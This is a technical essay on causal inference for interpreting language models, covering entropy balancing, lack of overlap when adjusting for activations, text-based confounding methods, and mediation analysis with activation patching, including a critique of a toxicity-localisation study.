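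Entropy balancing, which Hainmueller introduced in 2012, finds the weights directly, without using the densities. The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1, and make the treatment and the confounders uncorrelated in the weighted sample. Of the sets of weights that meet these conditions, the method uses the one that minimises Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, which is the set closest to equal weights.

The earlier neuron fired on 400 of 500 politics prompts and 100 of 500 cooking prompts. If the weights must keep each topic at half of the sample and the neuron firing on half of it, firing and topic are uncorrelated only when the four combinations of topic and firing count equally, as 250 prompts each. Each prompt in the groups of 400 then gets a weight of 0.625, and each prompt in the groups of 100 gets 2.5 (before scaling the weights to add up to 1). With these weights, the toxic replies among prompts on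 which the neuron fires are 80 × 0.625 + 5 × 2.5 = 62.5 out of 500, which gives the correct 12.5% without estimating a propensity score.

Two yes-or-no variables with no correlation are independent, but zero correlation doesn't guarantee independence for continuous variables such as prompt vectors. *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments* reports that its weights reliably remove Pearson correlations, which measure only linear relationships. If prompts on one topic vary more than prompts on another, balancing the averages won't remove that difference. *Energy Balancing Weights for Mediation Analysis* (2026) proposes matching the whole joint distribution of mediator and covariates instead.

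Fotouhi and colleagues use a version of entropy balancing for continuous treatments from *End-to-End Balancing for Causal Continuous Treatment-Effect Estimation* (2021). Each weight is proportional to exp(−λ · g), where g contains products of prompt coordinates with topic and activation coordinates and λ is a vector of coefficients. They penalize the size of λ, so the balance only has to be approximate. A larger penalty brings the weights closer to equal, and equal weights make no adjustment. They don't report how large a penalty they used.

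The estimand also needs weights for combinations that never occurred, such as prompt j with the activation from prompt i. Fotouhi and colleagues compute these weights with the same exponential formula, which is an extrapolation that nothing in the data tests.

RoBERTa, the language model that turns the prompts into vectors, produces 768 numbers per prompt, and a Bloomz activation has 1,536, so there are about 1.2 million products for each prompt. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers reduce both vectors to their top 25 principal components, the directions along which they vary most, which leaves 625 products. They also clamp the contributions to the final average, moving the top 5% and the bottom 5% to the cutoff values. For speed, they compare each toxic reply with 200 randomly chosen prompts instead of all of them.

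### The experiment

Fotouhi and colleagues tested two small models, Bloomz 1B7 and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, both tuned to follow instructions without toxic language. They had the models complete prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset of sentence openings, and used GPT-4 to label each completion as toxic or not. They defined topic by sorting the prompts into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around a chosen number of centres.

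| Toxic replies | All prompts | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 1B7 | 7.5% | 8.7% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.2% | 5.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

They then plotted the average indirect effect for each of 25 MLPs in Bloomz and 33 in Phi-3-mini, with and without the topic adjustment. The curves were less steep with the adjustment, especially for Bloomz. They took this as a sign that more of the MLPs are responsible for toxic replies.

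The clusters differ little in toxicity. The largest gap is 2.1 points for Bloomz and 1.1 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 15 points between politics and cooking prompts in the invented neuron example. Even a component that was active on every prompt in the most toxic cluster and on none in the least toxic would have a spurious association of only 2.1 points in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues don't report how many prompts the rates are based on. With 1,000 prompts in three equal clusters, a gap of 2.1 points would be about one standard error. If these clusters cause so little confounding and the adjustment still changes the curves noticeably, it may be doing something other than removing confounding.

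### Is topic a confounder or a summary of the prompt?

In the graph, topic influences the prompt, which is reasonable because people usually have a subject before they write a sentence. But Fotouhi and colleagues appear to have computed their topic clusters from the prompts' own vectors, so the prompt influences the cluster label instead. That makes the label an effect of the treatment, and condition 1 of the backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for such a variable.

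The other arrow, from topic to reply, is also doubtful. A model with fixed parameters receives only the prompt, so the topic can affect the reply, and GPT-4's label, only through the prompt's text. Without that arrow, the backdoor path prompt ← topic → reply doesn't exist, and there is nothing to adjust for when estimating the effect of the whole prompt.

The clusters also make proper balancing impossible if the researchers formed them in the same space that they balanced. For example, if each prompt is a single number, k-means might put the prompts at 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and those at 7, 8 and 9 in another. Standard balancing requires both clusters to have the same weighted average, but the first average can't be above 3 and the second can't be below 7, so no weights can make them equal. The same problem arises with 25 numbers per prompt, because k-means divides the space into convex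 regions that don't overlap. The penalty on λ lets the algorithm return weights anyway, but they leave part of the correlation in place. Clustering on all 768 numbers and then balancing on 25 would make balancing easier, though probably not by much, because the directions that separate the clusters tend to be those along which the vectors vary most.

Topic could still be a confounder in two ways. One comes from the compression. The treatment in the calculation is 25 numbers that summarise the prompt, but the model responds to the whole prompt, so anything the summary omits can affect both the component and the reply. Fotouhi and colleagues compress the vectors because the prompt determines every activation, which violates the overlap assumption. With fewer dimensions, it is more likely that another prompt could have produced the same activation. But a summary that contains less leaves more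 of the prompt as an unmeasured confounder, and a cluster label that comes from the same RoBERTa vector can recover very little of what is missing.

The treatment could instead be the component's *activation*. In recordings, topic is then part of the confounding that the prompt causes, which matches the reason Fotouhi and colleagues give for the study. However, their graph makes the prompt the treatment, and three clusters capture only a small part of what prompts have in common.

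Researchers who study how texts affect readers face a similar problem. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask how an email's politeness affects the time it takes to get a reply. Topic is a confounder because politeness is only one property of the text. Adjusting for the entire email fails because the email determines whether it is polite. They therefore discard the part of the text that depends on politeness alone and adjust for the rest.

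In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) use a list of words to separate the treatment from the confounders. If the treatment is positive or negative sentiment in a product review, they mask words such as "loved" and "hated" before learning a representation of the review. The representation can then still contain the product category, which is a confounder. They advise against erasing all information about the treatment with a method like LEACE, because a confounder predicts the treatment by definition and would be erased too. The same approach could work for toxicity. The treatment might be whether the prompt contains an insult, and the adjustment set might be a representation of the prompt with the insults masked.

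The effect that activation patching measures has no backdoor path, because the researcher sets the activation, although Fotouhi and colleagues also say that patching doesn't remove the influence of confounders. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that read images and text, starts from nearly the same graph as theirs, with a hidden common cause of an attention head's activation and the output. It swaps in activations from clean runs instead of adjusting for the confounder.

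### Does a gentler slope mean that toxicity is spread out?

A curve also becomes less steep when every effect shrinks by the same proportion. If three layers have effects of 10, 5 and 1 before adjustment and 5, 2.5 and 0.5 after it, the slope halves but the first layer still accounts for 62.5% of the total. Shares like these are needed to support a claim about localisation, but Fotouhi and colleagues base their argument on the slope.

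Clamping can also make a curve misleading. Suppose a component has no effect on toxicity. On 1,000 insulting prompts, it is in its usual state 960 times, and a quarter of the replies are toxic in either state, so 240 toxic replies come from the usual state and 10 from the other. On mild prompts, the component is in its usual state 48% of the time, so replies from the usual state get a weight of 0.5 and the rest get a weight of 13. The weighted total of toxic replies is 120 + 130 = 250, the same as the unweighted count, which correctly gives no indirect effect. But the ten replies with a weight of 13 are only 4% of the toxic replies, so clamping the top 5% of weights reduces theirs to 0.5. The total falls to 125, and the component appears to have an indirect effect of −12.5 points.

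The severity of this problem in the real data depends on how uneven the weights are. It should be worst for components whose activations carry the most information about the prompt, and that amount could easily vary from layer to layer. Part of the slope in both the adjusted and unadjusted curves may therefore reflect how well each layer's activations identify the prompt.

The curves may not show MLPs. Bloomz 1B7 has 24 layers and Phi-3-mini has 32, with one MLP in each. Fotouhi and colleagues call the vectors "hidden states" in one place, and a widely used software library returns one hidden state per layer plus the starting vector, which makes 25 for Bloomz 1B7 and 33 for Phi-3-mini. If they recorded these hidden states, each vector is the residual stream and contains the output of every earlier layer, including attention.

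Changing the weighting method can also change which mediator appears to carry the effect. Kawato reanalysed an experiment with 265 participants, some of whom read a negative news story about an immigrant. Three methods gave fairly similar estimates of the story's total effect on attitudes to immigration. The estimated indirect effect ran through perceived harm under two of the methods and mostly through anxiety under the third.

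Model-editing studies give mixed evidence about where toxicity is localised. *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* traced toxic replies to early MLP layers of GPT-2-XL. Editing those layers cut the share of toxic replies from 62.86% to 28.61% but made the text less fluent. Editing random early layers also reduced toxicity, so the reduction alone doesn't show that the localisation was right. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) found the strongest toxicity-related differences in the first five MLP layers of a Qwen model, but the pattern differed in other models. Editing MLPs lowered toxicity by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in a small Llama model, while editing attention alone sometimes raised it.

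By contrast, *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* examined a common form of safety training and found that lower activation of toxic neurons accounted for only 4.9% of the reduction in toxicity. This fits the conclusion of Fotouhi and colleagues, but training may reduce toxicity through different components from those that produce it.

### What experiment would settle the matter?

Fotouhi and colleagues leave masking the identified components to future work, but this missing test is feasible for models of this size. A researcher would rank the MLPs with and without topic adjustment on one set of prompts. On a second set, they would replace each MLP's output with its output on another prompt about the same topic, to keep the topic fixed. Topic labels should come from something other than the prompt vectors, such as the website the text came from. If the adjustment works, the adjusted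 ranking should predict the measured effects better than the unadjusted one. The measured effects would also show whether a few layers account for most of the toxicity, although layers that compensate for one another could hide some of the effect.

Detecting a fall in toxic replies from 7.5% to 5% takes about 1,500 prompts per layer at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. Testing 24 layers, plus one set of ordinary runs, takes 37,500 short completions.

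Two easier checks could come first, and neither requires an intervention. The researcher could shuffle the toxicity labels among the prompts and recompute the curves, which should then be flat at zero. Any remaining slope comes from the weights and the clamping. The researcher could also construct an outcome with a known cause, such as one that depends on topic and the activation of layer 10, and see which method ranks layer 10 first. Neubrander and colleagues used artificial outcomes because nobody knows the true effects in real data. If the adjusted curve were flat even when a single layer was responsible for the outcome, the Bloomz result would not be evidence of where the model's toxicity comes from.

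## Why do activations rarely offer the overlap that adjustment needs?

The graph of a language model's forward pass gives a valid adjustment set for any component. The activations the component reads are its parents, and the parents of a treatment always satisfy the backdoor criterion. A researcher who records every layer has measured all of them without error. Adjusting for them still can't work, because the component computes its output from its parents alone, so the output can't vary once they are fixed.

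### One value for each input

A component's activation a is a deterministic function of p, everything the component reads, so a = f(p). The adjustment formula compares outcomes among cases with the same p and different values of a. But P(a | p) is 1 when a = f(p) and 0 for every other value, so no such cases exist and the formula is undefined. More recordings don't help, since a = f(p) holds in all of them. Adjusting for the full prompt fails for the same reason, because the prompt determines p and therefore a.

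Randomly sampling the reply doesn't create overlap either. The model samples the first token after computing the activations that led to it, so sampling can't vary them. Activations at later positions do vary between samples, but only because the sampled words differ, and those words also affect the rest of the reply. The words are therefore confounders, and adjusting for them removes the variation in the activations.

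A regression will often return an estimate even without overlap. Suppose p is a single number between −1 and 1, and two neurons in the same layer both output p when it is positive and 0 otherwise. No later layer uses neuron A, while neuron B raises a logit by 2 for each unit of its output. Regressing the logit on A and p gives a perfect fit, with a coefficient of 2 on A and 0 on p, but setting A to zero would leave the logit unchanged. Exact duplicates like these are unrealistic, but the problem is general. A never varies in the data when p is fixed, so the estimate comes entirely from the assumption that p affects the logit linearly.

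### What a coarser adjustment set leaves out

To restore overlap, the researcher has to adjust for less information about the prompt, such as a topic label or a short summary. Fotouhi and colleagues compressed each prompt to 25 numbers for this reason. Prompts with the same label can have different activations, so the formula can compare their replies. But whatever made the activations differ is now outside the adjustment set, and it may also affect the reply.

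Suppose that 400 of 500 politics prompts are angry and 100 are calm, and that a certain neuron fires on exactly the angry ones. The neuron has no effect on the replies, which are toxic on 24% of the angry prompts and 4% of the calm ones. If the researcher adjusts only for topic, the neuron seems to raise the toxicity rate on politics prompts from 4% to 24%. The researcher also needs to adjust for tone, because it affects both the neuron and the reply. But the data contain no angry prompts on which the neuron is silent and no calm prompts on which it fires, so the researcher can't compare prompts that have the same tone but differ in whether the neuron fires.

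### What near-failure does to the weights

The summary usually predicts the neuron well but not perfectly. Suppose the neuron fires on 99 of 100 politics prompts and on 1 of 100 cooking prompts. Overlap barely holds. Inverse propensity weighting gives the one politics prompt where the neuron is silent a weight of 1/0.01, or 100, and each of the 99 cooking prompts where it is silent a weight of about 1.01. The reply to that one politics prompt therefore gets half of the total weight in the estimate of how often replies are toxic with the neuron silent.

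The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how much uneven weights reduce precision. The neuron is silent on 100 prompts, one about politics with a weight of 100 and 99 about cooking with a weight of 1.01 each. Their effective sample size is 40,000/10,101, or about 4.

A common repair is to clip the propensity scores, treating anything below 0.1 as 0.1 and anything above 0.9 as 0.9. The silent politics prompt then has a weight of 10 and the 99 cooking prompts have a combined weight of 110, so politics makes up 8% of the silent group when it should make up 50%. The estimate is more stable, but it mostly compares cooking prompts with politics prompts, the confounded comparison the researcher wanted to avoid. Another common repair is to drop all prompts with scores outside the range, which would leave none here.

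Researchers can check for poor overlap before estimating anything. Let R be the error rate of the best possible classifier that predicts the treatment from the adjustment set. Neubrander and colleagues prove that the share of cases with propensity scores between α and 1 − α is at most R/α, because even the best classifier is wrong on each such case with probability at least α. So if a probe can predict whether the neuron fires with 99% accuracy on new prompts, at most 10% of prompts have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. At 99.9% accuracy, at most 1% do.

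### The same problem with texts

Researchers who study how texts affect readers have worked on this trade-off for longer. In *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) asked whether including a theorem raises a paper's chance of acceptance at a conference. A submission's subject is a confounder, but the data contained only abstracts, without subject labels. They assumed that the text held all the confounding information but was far too high-dimensional to adjust for directly.

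They therefore trained BERT, a language model, to turn each document into a short vector, called a causally sufficient embedding, that predicts both the treatment and the outcome. They proved that if the full text is a valid adjustment set, so is any summary that keeps all its information about either the treatment or the outcome under each treatment. A summary can be smaller still if it keeps only the information relevant to both treatment and outcome. In tests with real documents and simulated outcomes, their vectors gave better estimates than related embedding methods.

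The method still requires overlap, and neither kind of summary provides it for a neuron. A summary that keeps all the prompt's information about the treatment reveals whether the neuron fires, which leaves no overlap. To keep the information about the outcome instead, a summary must predict what the model would do on the same prompt with the neuron firing and with it silent, and only one of the two ever happens.

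Gui and Veitch summarise each text by two predicted outcomes, for example how quickly an email would get a reply if it were polite and if it were rude, and compute the propensity score from those two numbers alone. The prediction for the version nobody wrote is an extrapolation from other emails. When Neubrander and colleagues tested this method on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, only 2% to 6% of the reviews had propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Their own method, which masks the words that define the treatment, raised that share to between 87% and 98%.

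In a simpler simulation they summarised documents by topic proportions, two of which encoded the treatment. The true effect was 0.5, and the unadjusted estimate was off by 0.110. With all the topics in the adjustment set, 99.98% of documents had propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, and weighting reduced the error only to 0.090. After masking, 1.7% of documents had scores that extreme, and the error was 0.009.

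Masking can't do the same for a neuron. The proof that it preserves overlap assumes that the true confounders leave the treatment uncertain. This is reasonable for product reviews, since people can love or hate both books and films. Overlap fails there only because the embedding also contains the words "loved" and "hated". In a transformer, the confounders are the earlier activations, which determine the neuron's activation exactly. To get overlap, the researcher would have to find something that the neuron reads and that affects the output in no other way. A layer commonly has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the other neurons together probably read every direction that this one reads. Some of those neurons may not affect the output, but finding out which ones requires interventions.

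### Residualising embeddings

Steering can create the same problem in the texts it produces. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* used sparse autoencoder features to steer three language models' replies to comments from city council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit posts. Applying 25 steering strengths for each feature to 300 texts from each source gave 607,500 replies. The aim is to show people such replies and measure, for example, how insults affect them.

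The treatment was how strongly the feature was present in the finished reply, not the steering strength, which the researchers set. They compared the top fifth of replies with the bottom fifth. To balance the source texts, they kept only those that had produced replies in both groups. But steering towards insults may also change a reply's length or subject, which can confound the comparison.

Adjusting for an embedding of the reply can leave little overlap, because a good embedding also contains the insults. In this study, the embeddings predicted the treatment almost perfectly. The estimator compares the part of the outcome that the embedding does not predict with the part of the treatment that it does not predict, so it had very little variation in the treatment to use.

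The researchers therefore residualised the embeddings by predicting each coordinate from the treatment and subtracting the prediction. They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the two groups still differ in other respects after adjustment and L measures how sensitive the outcome is to those differences. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, the average error was 3.9 to 4.3 with the raw embeddings, depending on the language model, and 1.2 to 1.6 after residualising. Deleting only the embeddings' first principal component, which held much of the information about the treatment, gave errors of 1.0 to 1.2.

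These figures probably overstate how well the method works. With a yes-or-no treatment, predicting a coordinate from the treatment amounts to taking each group's average. Suppose insulting replies average 60 words and the others 80, and readers prefer longer replies. After residualising, the length variable contains only each reply's difference from its group's average, so both groups average zero. The 20-word gap that caused the confounding is still present in the replies but no longer in the adjustment set. In a linear regression, adding a variable uncorrelated with the treatment doesn't change the treatment's coefficient, so adjusting for the residualised length gives exactly the unadjusted estimate.

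Neubrander and colleagues observed this when they applied LEACE, which also makes the two groups' averages equal, to their topic proportions. Every estimator they combined with it had the same error as no adjustment, 0.110. In their simulation, the outcome depended on the original topic proportions. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* instead simulated an outcome that depended on the *residualised* embeddings, so the confounding that residualising removes could not affect it. When the simulated relationships were linear, the plain difference between the groups should also have been about right, but the paper does not report that baseline. Its experiment does show that adjusting for raw embeddings can badly distort an estimate.

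The procedure can also produce very large errors. For features on which steering worked poorly, the average error with one Qwen model was 379 after residualising every coordinate, compared with 1.8 for the raw embeddings and 0.8 after deleting the first component.

### Selecting a few sparse autoencoder features

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, try to keep the confounders in the adjustment set while using as few variables as possible. They train a sparse autoencoder with 128 features, 32 of them active at a time, on embeddings of the texts. A regression that favours small sets then picks features that predict the treatment. They test on held-out data whether all 128 features predict the treatment better than the selected ones do, and the regression adds features until the test finds no difference.

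To check the method, they simulated a treatment and an outcome for 18,331 newsgroup posts and 62,007 EU legal texts. A text's topics affected both its chance of treatment and its outcome, but the true effect of treatment was always 2. They then used exact matching, which sorts texts into cells by their feature values and keeps only cells that contain both treated and untreated texts.

| Confounder | Features used for matching | Bias | Intervals that contain the true effect | Treated texts kept |
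|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion or not | none | 0.087 | 0% | all |
| Religion or not | all 128 | 0.006 | 92% | 0.4% |
| Religion or not | selected | 0.039 | 70% | 81.6% |
| Three topics | none | 0.157 | 0% | all |
| Three topics | all 128 | 0.021 | 95% | 0.3% |
| Three topics | selected | 0.027 | 77% | 4.8% |
| Five legal topics | none | 0.286 | 0% | all |
| Five legal topics | all 128 | 0.034 | 92% | 0.25% |
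| Five legal topics | selected | 0.031 | 91% | 0.42% |

In the simulation with three topics, every post had a true chance of treatment between 62% and 82%, so overlap was excellent. Matching on all 128 features still discarded 99.7% of the treated posts, because hardly any two posts agreed on every feature. Selecting features helped a great deal with religion, where the procedure picked a feature for Bible citations in all 100 runs and only one other feature in 40 or more of them. However, selection raised the bias from 0.006 to 0.039. It made almost no difference to how many legal texts were kept.

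Discarding texts was harmless here because the effect was the same for all of them. With a real treatment, an estimate from 0.3% of the texts might not apply to the rest.

Besides matching, Zhong and colleagues tried double machine learning, which combines an outcome model with a propensity model, like the doubly robust estimator. It kept every text, but none of its confidence intervals contained the true effect. With the raw embeddings and three topics, its bias was 0.191, worse than the 0.157 without adjustment.

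This way of selecting features would not give a study of neurons the overlap it needs. The selection stops only when the chosen features predict the treatment as well as the full set does. If the full set determines whether a neuron fires, the chosen features will too, and the propensity scores will still be 0 or 1. A smaller set helps when overlap exists but the sample is too small to fill the cells. The procedure also picks features by how well they predict the treatment, whether or not they affect the outcome, so it can add variables that increase any remaining bias. Zhong and colleagues leave selection by outcome to future work.

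### When to rerun the model and when to use the records

If the outcome is something the model computes, such as a logit or the toxicity of a reply, intervening is almost always better than adjustment because it doesn't depend on overlap in the recordings. With thousands of components to test, it makes sense to use recordings to choose which to test first.

The lack of overlap still matters for interpreting the result. If a prompt always makes the neuron fire, silencing the neuron puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself on that prompt. The measured effect is real, but we may learn little from it about how the model normally behaves.

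Human responses can't be rerun the way a model can, because nobody can show the same user a second reply in the same moment and mood. Suppose a company wants to know whether a feature in its model leads users to give low ratings. Irritation may change the prompt a user writes and also lower the rating they give, whatever the reply, so mood is a confounder that rerunning the model does not remove.

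The user sees only the reply, so it helps to split the question in two. The company can measure how the feature changes the replies by intervening on the feature. It has to use the records to estimate how a reply's properties change the ratings, but the records offer some overlap here because the model samples its replies. If 30% of the replies to a certain prompt would contain an apology, a recorded reply with an apology gets a weight of 1/0.3 and a recorded reply without one gets 1/0.7. The company can estimate the 30% by running the prompt many times. The user's mood can affect the reply only through the prompt, so adjusting for this probability also blocks the path through mood.

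But replies with apologies may also be longer or vaguer. Fong and Grimmer show in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that even randomly assigning whole texts to readers doesn't identify the effect of one property, because other properties of the text can confound it. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) propose writing the texts with a language model and using the model's internal representation to separate the property from the text's other properties.

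In *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) suggests estimating a concept's direction from pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. The treatment is then the activation's position along that direction, and the adjustment set is the rest of the activation. The two parts are at right angles, but this doesn't guarantee overlap. If all the rude texts in the data are political and none of the polite ones are, the rest of the activation can predict rudeness perfectly. Sood includes checks that can reject the claim that a concept has a clean direction, and describes the estimate as local and dependent on the model that produced the activations.

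When people wrote the texts and the responses have already happened, researchers can't rerun the process. Neubrander and colleagues used 8,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to test whether companies respond on time less often to hedged complaints than to confident ones. Hedged complaints got timely responses 3.3 percentage points less often. After adjustment with the hedging words masked, the difference was −0.6 points (95% interval −3.5 to 2.3), and every propensity score was between 0.1 and 0.9. But they had built the dataset by pairing each complaint that got a late response with the most similar one that got a timely response. If that similarity reflected hedging at all, the pairing would have pulled the estimate towards zero.

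## Can the effect of one component be separated from the paths around it?

Rerunning the model avoids the lack of overlap, because a researcher can set a component to any value on any prompt. But she usually wants to know how much of the prompt's influence on the output passes through that component, and other paths carry the rest in the same forward pass. Causal mediation analysis is the branch of causal inference that divides an effect between paths.

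### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between treating everybody and treating nobody. To find the direct effect, we must keep the drug from changing how much aspirin people take. Giving everyone the same dose of aspirin yields a *controlled* direct effect, while having each patient take what they would have taken without the drug yields the *natural* direct effect. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled effect at an aspirin dose above zero is not.

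Indirect effects are harder to define, because holding a variable constant can't block a direct arrow. Pearl solves this by withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken if they had received the drug.

In symbols, a is the treatment, a′ is the baseline, and M(a) is the value the mediator has under a. The nested quantity Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome under treatment a when the mediator has the value it would have had under a′. Averaged over all patients, the effects are

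- total effect: Y(a) − Y(a′)
- natural direct effect: Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
- natural indirect effect: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

A clinical trial can't measure the nested quantity because it involves the same patient with and without the drug, but activation patching measures it directly in a language model.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this method to the study of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave versions of GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. In their example, "he" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by leaving "nurse"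 in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". They measured the direct effect by changing the word to "man" and keeping the neuron at its "nurse" value.

In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The effects of changing each head separately added up to within 12% of the effect of changing all heads at once. For neurons, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another.

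Some of that reinforcement may come from the choice of measure, because adding to a logit difference multiplies the ratio of probabilities. If ten components each added the same amount to the logit difference between "he" and "she", and together produced the 92.6 above, each would have an effect of only 0.57 by itself. These effects would sum to 5.7, even though the components don't interact on the logit scale. The heads were tested on sentences where the total effect was small (0.25 for GPT-2 small), and for small effects multiplying and adding give nearly the same result.

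### Two directions for a patch

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two ways of patching between a clean prompt and a corrupted one. *Denoising*, used in the "Mary and John" patch from the first section, copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising*, which includes resample ablation, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

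With the clean prompt as a and the corrupted prompt as a′, the two estimates are

- denoising: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- noising: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The difference between denoising and noising M lies in everything other than M. What earlier layers wrote to the residual stream continues past M, and heads in the same layer add to it. Together these form M's bypass, B, which has its corrupted value during denoising and its clean value during noising.

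Suppose M and B are each 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, and the output is Y = M + B + 2MB. The corrupted run gives 0 and the clean run gives 4. Denoising M (setting it to 1 in the corrupted run) gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, an effect of 1. Noising M (setting it to 0 in the clean run) gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, an effect of 4 − 1 = 3. The two estimates differ even though neither has sampling error or confounding.

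Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that this holds in general. The denoising effect is what they call the pure indirect effect, and the noising estimate is the pure effect plus an interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

In the example, INT is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, which accounts for the gap between 1 and 3. The total effect of 4 is the sum of the pure indirect effect (1), the pure direct effect (1) and the interaction (2). The term "natural indirect effect" can be confusing because Vaidvanathan and colleagues use it for the noising estimate, while Vig and colleagues and Pearl use it for the pure indirect effect.

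| Output | Denoising M | Noising M | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M AND B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M OR B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| M + B + 2MB | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The two middle rows are Heimersheim and Nanda's example. If the output needs both M and B, restoring M alone (denoising) has no effect, but breaking M alone (noising) breaks the output. If either component is enough, restoring M restores the output, and breaking M has no effect. Noising alone will therefore miss components that have a substitute, and denoising alone will miss components that only work together with another.

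Denoising also attributes the effects of earlier components to a later one. In another of their examples, an attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses both words to predict "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already includes the head's effect. Denoising the head alone does not restore it, because the word "Peace" is still missing, but noising identifies both components.

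The name "pure" is slightly misleading, because the pure effect depends on which prompt we call the baseline. If we make the clean prompt the baseline, the two directions swap places and the size of M's pure effect in the example changes from 1 to 3. The interaction is 2 under either labelling. It seems better to treat 1 and 3 as the effects of M in two different surroundings than to treat one as the true effect and the other as contaminated.

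### The recanting witness

In most fields researchers couldn't calculate either number. The residual stream just below a component, W, is an effect of the prompt, and it feeds both the component and its bypass:

prompt → W → M → output
prompt → W → bypass → output

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) starts from the same structure with different letters. W is a common cause of the mediator M and the outcome, so M ← W → output is a backdoor path. Adjusting for W would block this path, but it would also remove the indirect effect, because W is itself a mediator between the prompt and M. The estimates Fotouhi and colleagues made from recordings have this problem whether or not they adjust for topic.

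*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows that experiments don't help either. Its example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The question is how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia then has to be as it is with AZT on the direct path to survival, and as it is without AZT on the path through antibiotics. Such a variable is called a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

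An example with invented numbers shows why randomised trials cannot give the answer. Half of all patients get pneumonia with AZT, and half get it without. Patients with pneumonia die unless they take antibiotics, and doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients. AZT can affect patients only by changing whether they get pneumonia. In one population, the same people get pneumonia either way. In another, AZT prevents pneumonia in everyone who would have had it and causes it in everyone else. Any randomised trial would give the same results in both populations. But if patients on AZT took the antibiotics they would have taken without it, everyone in the first population would live and half of the second would die, because the people whose pneumonia AZT caused would get no antibiotics.

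Some statisticians prefer to avoid nested quantities. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) defines mediation in terms that future randomised trials could test, and proves that its definition is closely related to the nested one unless there is a recanting witness.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component of a transformer, so they suspect that patching can't isolate a component's effect.

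A researcher who can patch the model can calculate Y(a, M(a′)) exactly. But M's effect depends on the value of the bypass, so she still has to choose that value.

### When the choice matters

The size of the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component (δ_M), how far it moves the bypass (δ_B), and how curved the rest of the model is between those points. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

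INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. If the rest of the model is linear there, the interaction is zero however far the activations move.

In the example, both lengths are 1 and the curvature is 2, so the limit is 2, which equals the actual interaction. If M and B moved only from 0 to 0.5, the pure effect would halve, from 1 to 0.5, while the interaction would fall to a quarter, from 2 to 0.5. Using more similar prompts therefore reduces the interaction faster than the pure effect.

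Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head in several models by both estimates and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree completely. It was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. For indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" task), it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three new names. It was 0.513 for Greater-Than, in which the model completes the end year of an event and the corrupted prompt changes the start year to one ending in 01. The correlation was sometimes lower in larger models, at 0.15 for indirect object identification with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

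Many heads have almost no effect on a given task, but changes in their order affect a rank correlation as much as changes in the order of the important heads. The lowest correlations may therefore exaggerate the disagreement, though the results for individual heads below show disagreement about the top-ranked heads too.

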